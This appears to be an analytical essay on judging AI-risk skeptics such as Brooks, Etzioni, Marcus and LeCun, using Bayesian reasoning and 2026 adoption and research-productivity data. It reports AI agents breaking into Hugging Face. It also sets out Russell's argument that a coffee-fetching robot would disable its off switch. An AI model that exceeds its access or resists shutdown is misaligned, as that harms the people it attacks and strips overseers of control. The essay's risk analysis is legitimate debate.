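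The observer should read the study if he can, because once he knows its contents, the critic's motives for citing it no longer affect how he should judge it. But he has seen only the one result she chose to cite, so he should also look for results she didn't mention, and search as hard as she did.

### Assumptions that save a theory

A critic can also keep her conclusion by changing an assumption around it. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that scientists do this all the time. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) summarizes his view that a scientific theory has a hard core of central claims and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses, which connect the core to what people observe. When a prediction fails, scientists can change the belt and leave the core alone. Lakatos judged a series of theories by whether each change added new predictions and whether some of those came true. Philosophers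 call a research programme that passes this test progressive, and one that only adjusts to failed predictions degenerating.

The orbit of Uranus did not fit Newton's theory of gravity, so in 1845 the astronomers Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams each calculated that an unseen planet could be pulling on it. Astronomers found the planet, Neptune, a year later. Le Verrier then explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit with another unseen planet, Vulcan. Several astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, and Le Verrier died believing in it, but it does not exist. Einstein's general relativity later accounted for Mercury's orbit without it.

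Gershman asks when it is rational to blame the assumption and keep the core, and takes his answer from a formula by the philosopher Michael Strevens. Written as odds, it is

new odds on the core = old odds × (1 − confidence in the assumption, if the core is true)

Suppose the critic is 90 percent sure that current methods can't produce general intelligence, and 50 percent sure that only a generally intelligent system could pass a certain exam. A system built with current methods then passes, so at least one of these beliefs is wrong. Her odds on the first belief fall from 9:1 to 4.5:1, or 82 percent, and she can reasonably conclude that the exam doesn't require general intelligence. If she had been 90 percent sure of the second belief too, her odds on the first would have fallen to 0.9:1, or 47 percent.

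The formula therefore favors critics who expressed doubts about the exam before anyone passed it. It also limits how often a critic can use this defense. After three such exams that she trusted at 50 percent each, her odds on the core fall to about 1.1:1, or 53 percent.

Gershman concludes that keeping a belief after a failed prediction is not necessarily irrational, though he leaves open whether people actually reason this way. His formula also assumes that the observation was certain unless the core and the assumption were both true. If a system built with current methods had only a 50 percent chance of passing even a flawed exam, the critic's odds would be halved again.

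The critic can make her defense more like the Neptune hypothesis by making a prediction that can be tested. If she says the exam's questions had leaked into the system's training data, the system should do much worse on fresh questions. If it does just as well and she then says the fresh ones must have leaked too, her defense looks more like the Vulcan hypothesis.

A common skeptical position in 2026 is that AI is more capable than many people expected, but businesses and institutions will absorb it slowly. This is a saving assumption too, and recent data can test it.

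### Adoption by US firms

Nearly four years after the release of ChatGPT, 24.6 percent of American businesses reported using AI in the US Census Bureau survey covering late September and early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Businesses that use it often report few effects. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said that AI had not changed employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

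These figures mainly support the conclusion that action now is unwarranted, and they support it only for some dangers. Slow adoption leaves more time to prepare if the danger is that companies and governments gradually hand their decisions to machines. It is weaker evidence that human-level AI is far off, because a firm may ignore a capable system out of habit, cost or legal caution. It is no evidence that advanced AI would be safe. A system can also do harm before most firms use it, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

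Recent figures also show adoption rising. The share of businesses using AI was 17.3 percent in November 2025, so it grew by about seven percentage points in less than a year. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charts the same survey by company size and finds that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI by October 2026. He had been reminded of a chart that the investment firm Apollo published in September 2025, which appeared to show adoption slowing at large companies. A skeptic could fairly have cited that chart at the time, but she would need to drop it now. (The Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so Willison doesn't treat the older and newer figures as one series.)

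The reported rate of AI use also depends on whom a survey asks and what it counts as use. Yotzov and colleagues found that 69 percent of firms use AI, although the executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86 percent of small businesses that had gone through a Goldman Sachs training programme use AI, and that 15 percent had fully integrated it into their operations. Those businesses are not a representative sample. A critic who wants a low number and an opponent who wants a high one can therefore both find one to quote accurately.

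### Much more code, slightly more software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested whether AI's help with a task leads to more finished products. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools, and compared what the two did afterward. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

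| Measure of output | After adopting the AI tools, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Requests to merge changes into a project | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

The gains shrink at each step toward a finished product. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a weak-link model, in which people still have to review, test and release what AI writes, and more code cannot replace their work. They also examined four large app marketplaces, where the number of new apps had generally grown but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch had not.

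This moderately supports the conclusion that human-level AI is far off. A system that could do everything a developer does would also review and release the work, so the bottleneck shows that AI tools could not yet do the whole job or that firms did not yet trust them to. The study gives less support to the other two conclusions. Human review may catch dangerous mistakes, but companies have a commercial reason to reduce it. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, an article about the study, Eastwood passes on Demirer's advice to look for places where AI can ease such bottlenecks, including approvals.

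The study also contains evidence for the other side. Autocomplete raised releases by 10 percent, and the agents that work alongside developers raised them by another 20 percent, so newer tools help more with finishing software as well as writing it. Eastwood notes that Demirer's team did not estimate how the agents that work alone affect releases, because those agents cannot release software directly. The study also leaves out software that companies build for their own use. That includes AI companies' research code, which matters most to whether AI will speed up its own development.

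### Feedback loops in AI research

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress has reached self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI systems would keep speeding up AI progress even if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power. In their basic model, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help find better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself only if each round of improvement leads to another that is at least as large.

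They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They estimate that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the index, and that a given percentage increase in research effort eventually raises efficiency by about the same percentage. Each point must then raise research productivity by about 15 percent (roughly 1 divided by 6.5) for the loop to sustain itself.

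The estimate of the actual gain comes from comparing Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with its later model Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9 percent per point, so each round of improvement leads to a next round only a little over half as large. At 15 percent per point, the engineers would have been about nine times as productive.

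A skeptic could fairly cite this result. The lead author works at METR, a nonprofit that assesses the dangers of advanced AI, so he has no obvious interest in a reassuring answer. Other work also fits the result. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to a robot that helps pick apples, reflecting the common observation that the agents only pick low-hanging fruit. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six AI models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that people had already optimized heavily. Each could spend up to $10,000, but they made only small contributions.

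The result supports the conclusion that human-level AI is far off, but only by making one fast route to it less likely. Progress can stay fast without a self-sustaining loop because companies keep adding computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's supply of AI chips grows 3.3-fold each year. The result supports waiting to prepare only if preparation would take less time than ordinary progress leaves, and it doesn't support the claim that advanced AI would be safe. Cunningham and colleagues write that an acceleration would leave less time to put safeguards in place, so their finding is reassuring only as long as it remains true.

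The old conclusion may not hold for long. Cunningham and colleagues say that AI's effect on research appears to be growing, and an average over 16 points would hide a recent jump. Willison describes a chart from OpenAI in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 by late August. Spending doesn't measure results, but Anthropic has also compared its models with its researchers at choosing the next step in AI research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the models released in 2025 made the better choice 50 percent of the time, and a newer one did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

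The calculation is also sensitive to its assumptions. The 15 percent threshold assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of ten times a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent they observed. Other corrections would favor the skeptic. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, and the threshold would rise if research effort is now growing faster than they assumed. In a METR note (2026), two of the co-authors call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. An observer should therefore lower his estimate of the probability of a sudden acceleration only slightly, and expect to revise it when AI companies publish better data.

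## Signs that tell the three explanations apart

Our critic kept her dismissal after losing her reason for it, and each explanation of that would leave different traces in what she has written and said. An observer can look for five signs:

1. Her new reason was on record before the old one failed.
2. Her confidence moved although her verdict did not.
3. She said in advance what would change her verdict, and kept to it.
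4. Her new reason makes a prediction that could fail.
5. Nothing moved, and she never named a condition.

The table gives the probability of each sign under each explanation. These probabilities are assumptions, like the numbers in the worked example, and an observer who disagrees with one can substitute his own. The last two columns show the observer's updated beliefs after seeing only that row's sign in a critic who persists. As before, he starts at 50:50 on whether the risk is serious, with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 on the three explanations.

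| What the record shows | Unstated grounds | Prior before argument | New evidence | Resulting weight on a prior before argument | Resulting chance that the risk is serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence alone | – | – | – | 61% | 43% |
| New reason on record earlier | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 45% | 41% |
| Confidence moved, verdict did not | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 35% | 38% |
| Named a condition and kept to it | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 20% | 35% |
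| New reason makes a risky prediction | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 41% | 39% |
| Nothing moved, no condition named | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 86% | 48% |

An earlier record of the critic giving the same reason almost rules out new evidence as the explanation, because a fact that emerged in 2024 can't appear in an essay from 2015. The record favors unstated grounds, although in this case she had stated them to a different audience. It doesn't rule out a prior that came before the argument, since anyone who has defended a conclusion for years will have tried several reasons.

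If a critic moves from "impossible" to "I doubt it" after her reason is refuted, she has shown that her confidence rested at least partly on that reason, even if a newspaper would summarize both statements the same way.

The best evidence that a critic's dismissal doesn't rest on a prior she held before any argument is that she said what would change her mind and kept to it, because this gave other people a way to show that she was wrong. It counts for less if nothing has tested the condition. For example, a critic who promises to worry once a machine has won every Nobel Prize has risked very little by keeping her word so far.

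The last row is mostly the absence of the second and third signs, so an observer who counts it shouldn't also count their absence against her. An earlier record and a risky prediction are closer to independent. If he finds both, the weights become 68 percent for unstated grounds, 29 percent for a prior before argument and 3 percent for new evidence.

The values in the final column range from 35 to 48 percent. Even an excellent record lowers the observer's estimate by only 8 points more than persistence alone does, because one critic's verdict is weak evidence.

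### How the signs can mislead

Interviews distort the first sign. Suppose a critic has five reasons and mentions one of them, chosen at random, in each of three interviews. Any given reason has a 51 percent chance of never coming up (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If she raises it in a fourth interview, after another reason has failed, it will look newly invented. The observer should therefore search her essays and lectures, where she chose the subject, before concluding that a reason is new. The opposite error is possible with a critic who publishes every week, because she has probably mentioned almost every reason at some point.

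Conditions that a critic sets for changing her mind are harder to interpret. Suppose she says she will take AI risk seriously once cars drive themselves. A company then runs taxis with nobody at the wheel, but the cars send pictures to a control room in situations they can't handle. Her condition has literally been met, but she can fairly answer that this isn't what she meant. Nobody can write a condition that anticipates every odd way of meeting it, and a critic with several reasons may have named only the main one.

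She can't keep giving this answer, though. Suppose a careful critic leaves out an important clause 40 percent of the time, while a critic who would never change her mind always finds one missing. One added clause then has a likelihood ratio of 2.5 in favor of the second kind of critic, and three have a ratio of almost 16. The remedy is to ask her early what would count as a car driving itself, and to write down her answer before anyone builds one.

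### Rodney Brooks

Rodney Brooks directed the computer science and AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, published by Robohub in November 2014, he told people who feared malevolent AI to "relax. Chill." He thought it was a mistake to worry about such AI "anytime in the next few hundred years".

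He argued that people were mistaking progress on one part of intelligence for progress on all of it. Deep learning could sort pictures of cats without understanding what a cat is, and it gave a machine no goals of its own. A malevolent AI would need to understand the world directly, have hands or tools that could outdo human ones, and understand people well enough to outwit them. He thought each of these was much harder than landing a winged machine on a branch, which engineers had only just managed after more than a century of flight.

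Brooks relied partly on Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts predict AI no better than anyone else, which AI Impacts later traced to spreadsheet errors. The finding never supported his conclusion very well. He took it to show that nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, but in that case nobody can rule out the next few decades.

His essay also contains something like a condition for changing his mind. If someone showed him a simulation of a simple worm's brain that produced all the worm's behavior, he might start to believe that simulating a human cortex had some chance of success within 50 years. But language models weren't made by copying brains, and he named nothing that would make him worry about AI built in some other way.

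Brooks does better on the first sign. *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015) already states in its title the objection he now makes to language models, that we can infer wider competence when a person performs a task well but not when a machine does. Another of his reasons directly concerns existential risk. *AI Risks*, an October 2023 essay by Schneier and Nathan Sanders, reports his view that the dangers will not be sudden, so people will see them coming and have time to change course. Brooks had made a similar argument in a 2017 essay on common mistakes in predicting AI. Both reasons predate ChatGPT, so he did not think of them to replace a forecast that ChatGPT had damaged.

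On January 1, 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to score them every year until 2050. Each prediction is that something will happen no earlier than a certain year, by a certain year, or not in his lifetime. The table shows a selection with his own scoring, from *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) and his late July update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

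| Prediction from 2018 | Result by his account |
|---|---|
| AI's next big thing after deep learning arrives between 2023 and 2027, from work already published | Right. Language models arrived in 2023 and grew out of a 2017 paper |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US sales no earlier than 2027 | Right. They were under 8.5% in 2025 |
| A robot that can help the elderly with several physical tasks comes no earlier than 2028 | Right, scored early. No such robot is in sight |
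| Conversational agents with long-term context are in use in 2025 | Wrong. He was too optimistic about memory |
| Suborbital tourist flights run more than once a week by 2026 | Wrong. He was too optimistic |

Brooks concludes that his predictions held up well and that he erred mostly on the side of optimism, but he admits to some surprises. Asked whether he foresaw language models, he answers "No and yes", because he got the timing right but had no idea what the new thing would be. A year before he scored that prediction, he thought it might be a hybrid of neural networks and symbolic reasoning. He also did not foresee how fast SpaceX would expand its Falcon 9 launches, from 46 in the rocket's first eight years to a total of 582 eight years later.

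Brooks has also changed how he keeps score. In 2025 he added a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that look like what companies promised but depend on people behind the scenes. A critic could abuse such a category to reject any success he didn't expect, but Brooks has evidence for applying it to Waymo's driverless taxis. When the power failed across much of San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars blocked intersections. The company explained that the cars had been sending requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights faster than it could respond.

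In the July update he loosened his standard for what counts as a driverless taxi service. He had predicted that driverless taxis would serve 50 of the 100 biggest US cities no earlier than 2028, and he now counts services whose cars get help from remote operators. This makes his prediction more likely to fail, and a critic who only wanted a good score would have had no reason to do it. He still expects to be right, since Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. He also scored seven predictions ahead of their dates, which left 19 open, five of them with dates after 2050.

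Brooks's five newer predictions, for 2026 through 2035, are harder to score. One is that the dexterity of robots in use "will remain pathetic" compared with human hands. He gives no threshold for "pathetic", so people could still disagree in 2036 about whether he was right. A test such as buttoning an unfamiliar shirt within a minute would be easier to judge.

The Los Angeles Times' *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars, AI chatbots* (2026) presents the scorecard as an annual debunking of high-tech hype, and on robots that description is fair. But none of the 2018 predictions is about human extinction or loss of control. They are good evidence that he can judge how long it takes to get a machine out of the laboratory and into people's homes. That gives some support to the claim that human-level AI is far off, if human-level AI has to include a robot that can dress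 an elderly person, but very little to the claim that advanced AI would be safe. The 2014 essay listed better hands or tools than ours among the things a dangerous AI would need, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 are a problem for that claim because they had no hands.

His confidence about language models has moved somewhat. He recalls that ChatGPT once gave him detailed instructions that relied on nonexistent library functions. In the January scorecard, he says newer coding assistants have made real progress in a narrow field, which he attributes more to the controls around the models than to extra training.

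Brooks set out his general view of technology in August 2026, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He wrote that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid demonstration, that software typically takes twenty years or more to spread, and that any technology needs more than fifty years of wide use to reshape the economy. Hype moves much faster than any of these. When a reader asked whether the cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that this was the mistake of thinking "this time is different", and that there was no reason to assume it.

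This prior is defensible because he supports it with cases that anyone can check, such as Linux, shipping containers and household electricity. His reply to the reader is less defensible, because whether the cycles are getting shorter could be checked against adoption data, and he treated the question as a symptom of wishful thinking. The essay doesn't discuss existential risk, so it neither repeats nor withdraws the 2014 dismissal.

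Brooks's record therefore fits a mixture of two explanations. He had other grounds, which he stated publicly, and he has a strong prior that change is slow. His argument that people will see the danger coming deserves the most attention, because it is the one that bears on catastrophe. It holds only if progress is gradual enough to follow and people act on what they see. His "no and yes" is a small reason to doubt the first condition, since he had followed the field for decades and knew that something big was coming, but still didn't recognize it in advance.

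### Oren Etzioni

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, published an article in MIT Technology Review titled "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity". He had asked fellows of the main American AI association when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who answered, 92.5 percent said it was more than 25 years away or would never come.

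Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in the same magazine that November. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come but had drawn a conclusion about whether it was dangerous. An expert could expect it in thirty years and still be worried today. They also cited an earlier survey in which more than half the respondents gave at least a 15 percent chance that the effects of human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad.

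Their first point undercuts Etzioni's title but doesn't dispute his numbers. If 25 years is long enough to prepare, those numbers still give some support to the claim that action now is unwarranted.

Etzioni came back to the subject in February 2020 with a different argument, again in MIT Technology Review. Coal miners used to carry canaries, which collapsed from bad air before the miners did. He proposed that AI has canaries too, achievements that would come well before human-level AI and should raise the alarm. Englander (2020), in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, lists four:

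- systems that formulate their own learning problems
- fully self-driving cars
- AI doctors
- limited versions of the Turing test, such as Winograd schemas

He left out the full Turing test, in which a machine passes for a person in conversation, because a warning that came only when a machine passed it would be too late. This is a nearly ideal example of the third sign, because a noted skeptic said publicly what should alarm him and chose events he expected to happen before the danger arrived.

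At least one of Etzioni's canaries, machine success on Winograd schemas, had already appeared when his article came out in 2020. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that people resolve through common sense. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", the reader has to work out what is too big. A commenter on *Response to Oren Etzioni’s “How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization”* cited a jump in machine scores from 63 to 71 percent, against about 92 percent for people, as an example of how progress can surprise us. But *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), by Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, reports that several systems had passed 90 percent by 2019.

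The same commenter had doubted the value of this canary. The format is rigid and the problems are all of one kind, so developers can train for the test without producing a system that understands ordinary conversation. He would have been more impressed by a machine that passed a full Turing test run by an expert at asking tricky questions.

The other three are harder to call.

| Canary | For saying that it has collapsed | Against |
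|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | Waymo sells rides without a driver in several US cities | Remote staff advise the cars, and gig workers go out to close doors that passengers leave open |
| AI doctors | Software can give a diagnosis | A doctor also examines patients and takes responsibility for treating them |
| Formulating learning problems | By April 2026, in Anthropic's comparison, a model chose the better next research step 64% of the time | Choosing the next step in a project is less than deciding what the project should be |

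Each canary except the Winograd schemas has therefore collapsed on a loose reading but not on a strict one. Etzioni could have prevented some of this ambiguity by giving thresholds, such as a certain number of miles driven without human help. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2024) propose a more systematic method, in which a range of experts suggest milestones and draw a shared diagram of which ones lead to others. If skeptics and worriers both help draw it, neither side can easily say later that a milestone never mattered.

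Etzioni was still discussing warning signs in October 2020, a few months after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), he talked about the model's abilities and limits, and about the real signs that general AI is approaching. The interview was too early to show how he would respond to driverless taxis or AI systems that help with research. An observer can give him credit for naming conditions, which few critics do, but should withhold full credit until finding a later statement in which Etzioni says whether each warning sign has appeared and what follows from it.

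The canary argument's second premise is that once a canary collapses, there will be ample time to design off-switches and agree on limits. None of the four canaries tests this. Nobody knows how many years separate a solved Winograd schema from human-level AI, whereas a miner whose canary dies knows roughly how long he has to get out because other miners have been through it. Englander partly supports Etzioni by pointing out that engineers would have had to solve limited versions of the safety problem before anyone could put AI doctors and driverless cars into wide use. Whether those solutions would work for a much more capable system is, as he says, a separate debate.

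A warning also helps only if people notice it. The Winograd canary collapsed in 2019 without any general alarm, and an article published the following year recommended watching for it. This counts against the hope, which Brooks shares, that people will notice in time. But it is only one case, and this canary was the least alarming of the four.

The record as a whole is evidence against a pure prior that preceded any argument, because Etzioni's second argument was much better than his first and made claims that events could contradict. New evidence doesn't seem to explain the change either, since the argument about canaries relies on no fact that emerged between 2016 and 2020. The most likely explanation is that he had unstated grounds or looked for a better argument after the one based on the survey failed, but an observer can't tell which from his articles alone.

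### Gary Marcus

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has criticized neural networks in public since 1992. In 2020 he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis tested GPT-3 and called it "a fluent spouter of bullshit". They published examples of its failures in reasoning about causes, physical objects, other people's minds and mathematics. Later models got many of those examples right, and people who follow the field often cite him as a skeptic who keeps losing arguments and never changes his mind.

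The journalist Casey Newton made a version of this charge, and Marcus answered it in December 2024 in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. He argued that Newton confused fixing an example with fixing a class of errors. The published examples are now presumably in the training data, so a model can get them right without being any better at the kind of reasoning they were meant to test. Marcus held that none of the areas he and Davis had listed was close to being robustly solved.

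The distinction is sound, and observers can test it with new problems, just as they could test a claim that an exam had leaked. But "robustly" can mean almost anything until someone defines it with a number.

Suppose we write twenty fresh problems about physical objects and a model solves all twenty. A model that is right 60 percent of the time would do this about once in 27,000 attempts, so we can stop calling the class unsolved in that sense. A model that is right 90 percent of the time would do it 12 percent of the time, and one that is right 99 percent of the time would do it 82 percent of the time. The perfect score favors 99 percent over 90 percent by a factor of almost 7, which is good evidence but not conclusive. A rate of 90 percent may count as robust for an assistant that answers trivia, but even 99 percent doesn't for one that controls a chemical plant. If Marcus said which rate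 he had in mind, both sides could find out whether he was right.

In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its problems are new every year, so memorized answers can't explain the scores. Marcus could still say that competition problems are tidier than the mathematics people run into at work, and that a system may solve them and then make an elementary mistake elsewhere. But his 2020 list named mathematical reasoning as a general weakness, alongside the other three. An observer should now give that item much less weight than the claims about physical objects and other minds, which the Olympiad doesn't test.

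Marcus has conceded individual examples, too. He co-wrote the paper that reported the defeat of the Winograd schemas. He does fairly well on the five signs. His objection was on record decades before anyone used it to explain a chatbot's mistakes, and it predicts failures that anyone can look for. He also indicates roughly how confident he is. He would bet heavily that returns from making language models larger are diminishing "now or very soon", but he accepts that he could be wrong.

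He differs from the other critics in how he responds to that chance. He writes that if there is even a 5 percent probability that he is wrong about diminishing returns, people should start preparing immediately. He wouldn't risk the whole species on his being right. He wants strong regulation and a global treaty, with work on the treaty starting now because treaties tend to take a decade. He expects general AI eventually, through new ideas that combine language models with other methods.

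He also rejects the assumption that an unintelligent system must be harmless. He argues that language models already spread propaganda and discriminate against job applicants, and that a model that invents facts could be used to choose military targets. On this view, unreliability is dangerous, so every failure he documents is a reason for more caution. He criticizes Yann LeCun for downplaying the risks.

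Marcus therefore doesn't fit the pattern of a dismissal that outlives its reasons, at least as of that reply. Although his examples stopped holding, he kept the view that language models will not become general AI simply by growing. If that view turned out to be wrong, he would have less time to prepare than he expected, and the case for a treaty would get stronger. He has not claimed that the risk is negligible or can wait. Newton worried that other people take comfort from Marcus's arguments, and some may well do so, but they have to add the reassuring conclusion themselves. Anyone counting experts for and against taking the risk seriously should not include Marcus among those who dismiss it.

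## Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, compared with two colleagues who changed their minds

Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning. They have known one another for decades and watched the same advances. Hinton now gives AI a 10 to 20 percent chance of wiping out humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, and Bengio wants companies to stop building more capable systems. Forlini (2026) interviewed LeCun for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* and reported that he is not worried about extinction "at all". Andrew Ng, who in 2015 compared the worry to fearing overpopulation on Mars, still dismisses it too.

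### LeCun's reasons since 2016

LeCun has given at least seven reasons for calm. The dates show when each was clearly on record, though he may have held some earlier.

| Reason | On record by | What has happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence brings no drive to dominate | 2016 | Constant, and nothing has refuted it |
| Engineers will build in safeguards | 2019 | Constant, and untested on any system smarter than people |
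| Machines learn far less efficiently than teenagers or cats | 2022 | Constant, and still true of driving and housework |
| Text can't teach a machine how objects behave | 2022 | His example failed, and the general claim is weaker |
| AI will improve gradually | 2024 | Constant, and in dispute |
| Concentrated power is a bigger danger | 2024 | Constant, but no evidence that extinction is unlikely |
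| The recent incidents came from bad test environments | 2026 | New |

LeCun gave the first reason in 2016, when he ran AI research at Facebook, while answering questions on Quora. He wrote that people turn violent when threatened and want resources for themselves because evolution made them that way, and that machines won't behave like this unless someone builds it in. He added that if someone did build a dangerous general AI, other people could build a narrower one to destroy it.

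LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador developed the argument in a 2019 Scientific American article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argued that AI never had to evolve, so it never acquired a survival instinct. According to a summary by Turing Post, they also argued that intelligence supplies the means to a goal but not the goal itself, and that among animals the urge to dominate correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence. They concluded that stories of an AI takeover distract people from more likely and more mundane dangers.

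Stuart Russell replied in a Facebook discussion that autumn with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee, and there is a 2 percent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Its expected reward is 0.98 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch first. So it disables the switch, although it has no survival instinct and no wish to rule anyone.

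LeCun answered that nobody would be stupid enough to give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards. This is partly fair. With a penalty of 0.1 for touching the switch, disabling it would be worth 0.9 to the robot, so the robot would leave it alone. But if the chance of being switched off were 20 percent, leaving the switch alone would be worth only 0.8, and the same penalty would be too small. The designers also have to think of the switch, because they can't penalize an action that hasn't occurred to them.

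Russell's argument shows that LeCun's first reason, even if true, depends on the second, since a machine without any drive to dominate is safe only if its safeguards work.

### The object on the table

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022, Yann LeCun made two comparisons that he still uses. He said that most teenagers learn to drive in about 20 hours, while a car can't learn to drive itself properly after millions of hours of simulated practice. He also said that the most intelligent AI systems have less common sense than a house cat, which has only about 800 million neurons.

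Later in the interview he claimed that a model trained on text, however large, would never learn that when you push a table, an object on it moves too, because he believed no text explains this. Critics have quoted the claim ever since. By early 2023, OpenAI's models were correctly answering the question of what happens to the object.

LeCun chose the table example specifically to illustrate something that text does not contain, and he said models would "never" learn it. He could object that the interview made the example famous and put the answer into the training data, but models now also handle unpublished versions, such as a spoon on a tray on a moving cart. So the claim that text teaches nothing about such things is false, though whether it teaches enough is still an open question.

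He now argues for that second claim with a calculation, which Kiến Thức's *Bố già AI" bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh* sets out. A large language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens (pieces of words) of about 3 bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and her eyes send her brain about 2 megabytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 MB ≈ 115 terabytes

In 2024 LeCun used a figure of 20 megabytes a second for the child and a smaller amount of text for the model, which gave the child about 50 times as much data. With the newer figures, the child has only twice as much. In 2022 he had called the information in text tiny compared with what a machine would need, but his own figures no longer support that if information is measured in bytes. He can still argue that sight carries a kind of information that text lacks. This is plausible, and he has founded a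 company on it, but it concerns the best route to human-level AI, not whether such an AI would be safe.

### From the Munk debate to Seoul

In June 2023, LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opposed the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" at the Munk Debate in Toronto. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark supported it. LeCun argued, roughly, that people will prevent a catastrophe, because designers will give their machines goals that keep them subservient and good people's AI systems will stop bad people's.

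An observer should count these two defenses as one argument because the second depends on the first. If nobody knows how to make a powerful AI subservient, there will be no well-behaved AI systems to police the others.

The argument also leaves open how much effort prevention takes. Fires rarely destroy whole cities partly because cities pay for fire departments, so the rarity of such fires is no reason to close the departments. LeCun seems to think ordinary engineering will be enough, without special laws or a special field of research. His real disagreement with Bengio is about whether that is enough, which is easy to miss in a debate about whether AI "poses a threat".

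In 2024 LeCun came close to naming a condition for taking the problem seriously. When a researcher who had left OpenAI wrote that we urgently need to control AI much smarter than people, he replied that we should first have some hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. *Un pionier al Inteligenței Artificiale spune că AI rivalizează cu animalele*, a Romanian report on his Wall Street Journal interview that October, lists what he thinks cats have and frontier AI lacks: a mental model of the physical world, lasting memory, some ability to reason, and planning.

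Each of the four items could be tested separately, which makes the list better than a slogan. But he hasn't said which tests would count, or whether a system could become dangerous with only three. The combination also seems arbitrary, because a system that can plan and reason about computer networks may do a lot of damage before it can judge a jump onto a shelf.

LeCun gave his latest full statement in Seoul on October 12, 2026, which 박 (2026) reported for a Korean news site in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said an AI takeover is science fiction because current AI is not smart enough to control humanity. He also said no superhuman AI will suddenly appear, because progress comes gradually and in many fields. He argued that developers can tune language models not to give dangerous answers, and that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

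The comparison with jets also supports a good deal of regulation for AI. Flying became very safe, but with compulsory certification and independent investigation of crashes, and after many people had died.

He also said in Seoul that current AI only reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he had told an audience in April that AI systems fool us into thinking they are smart because they can manipulate language. The exception he made in Seoul may be the most important concession in his record, because software is what AI researchers write and what hackers attack, so it covers two of the abilities that worry people most.

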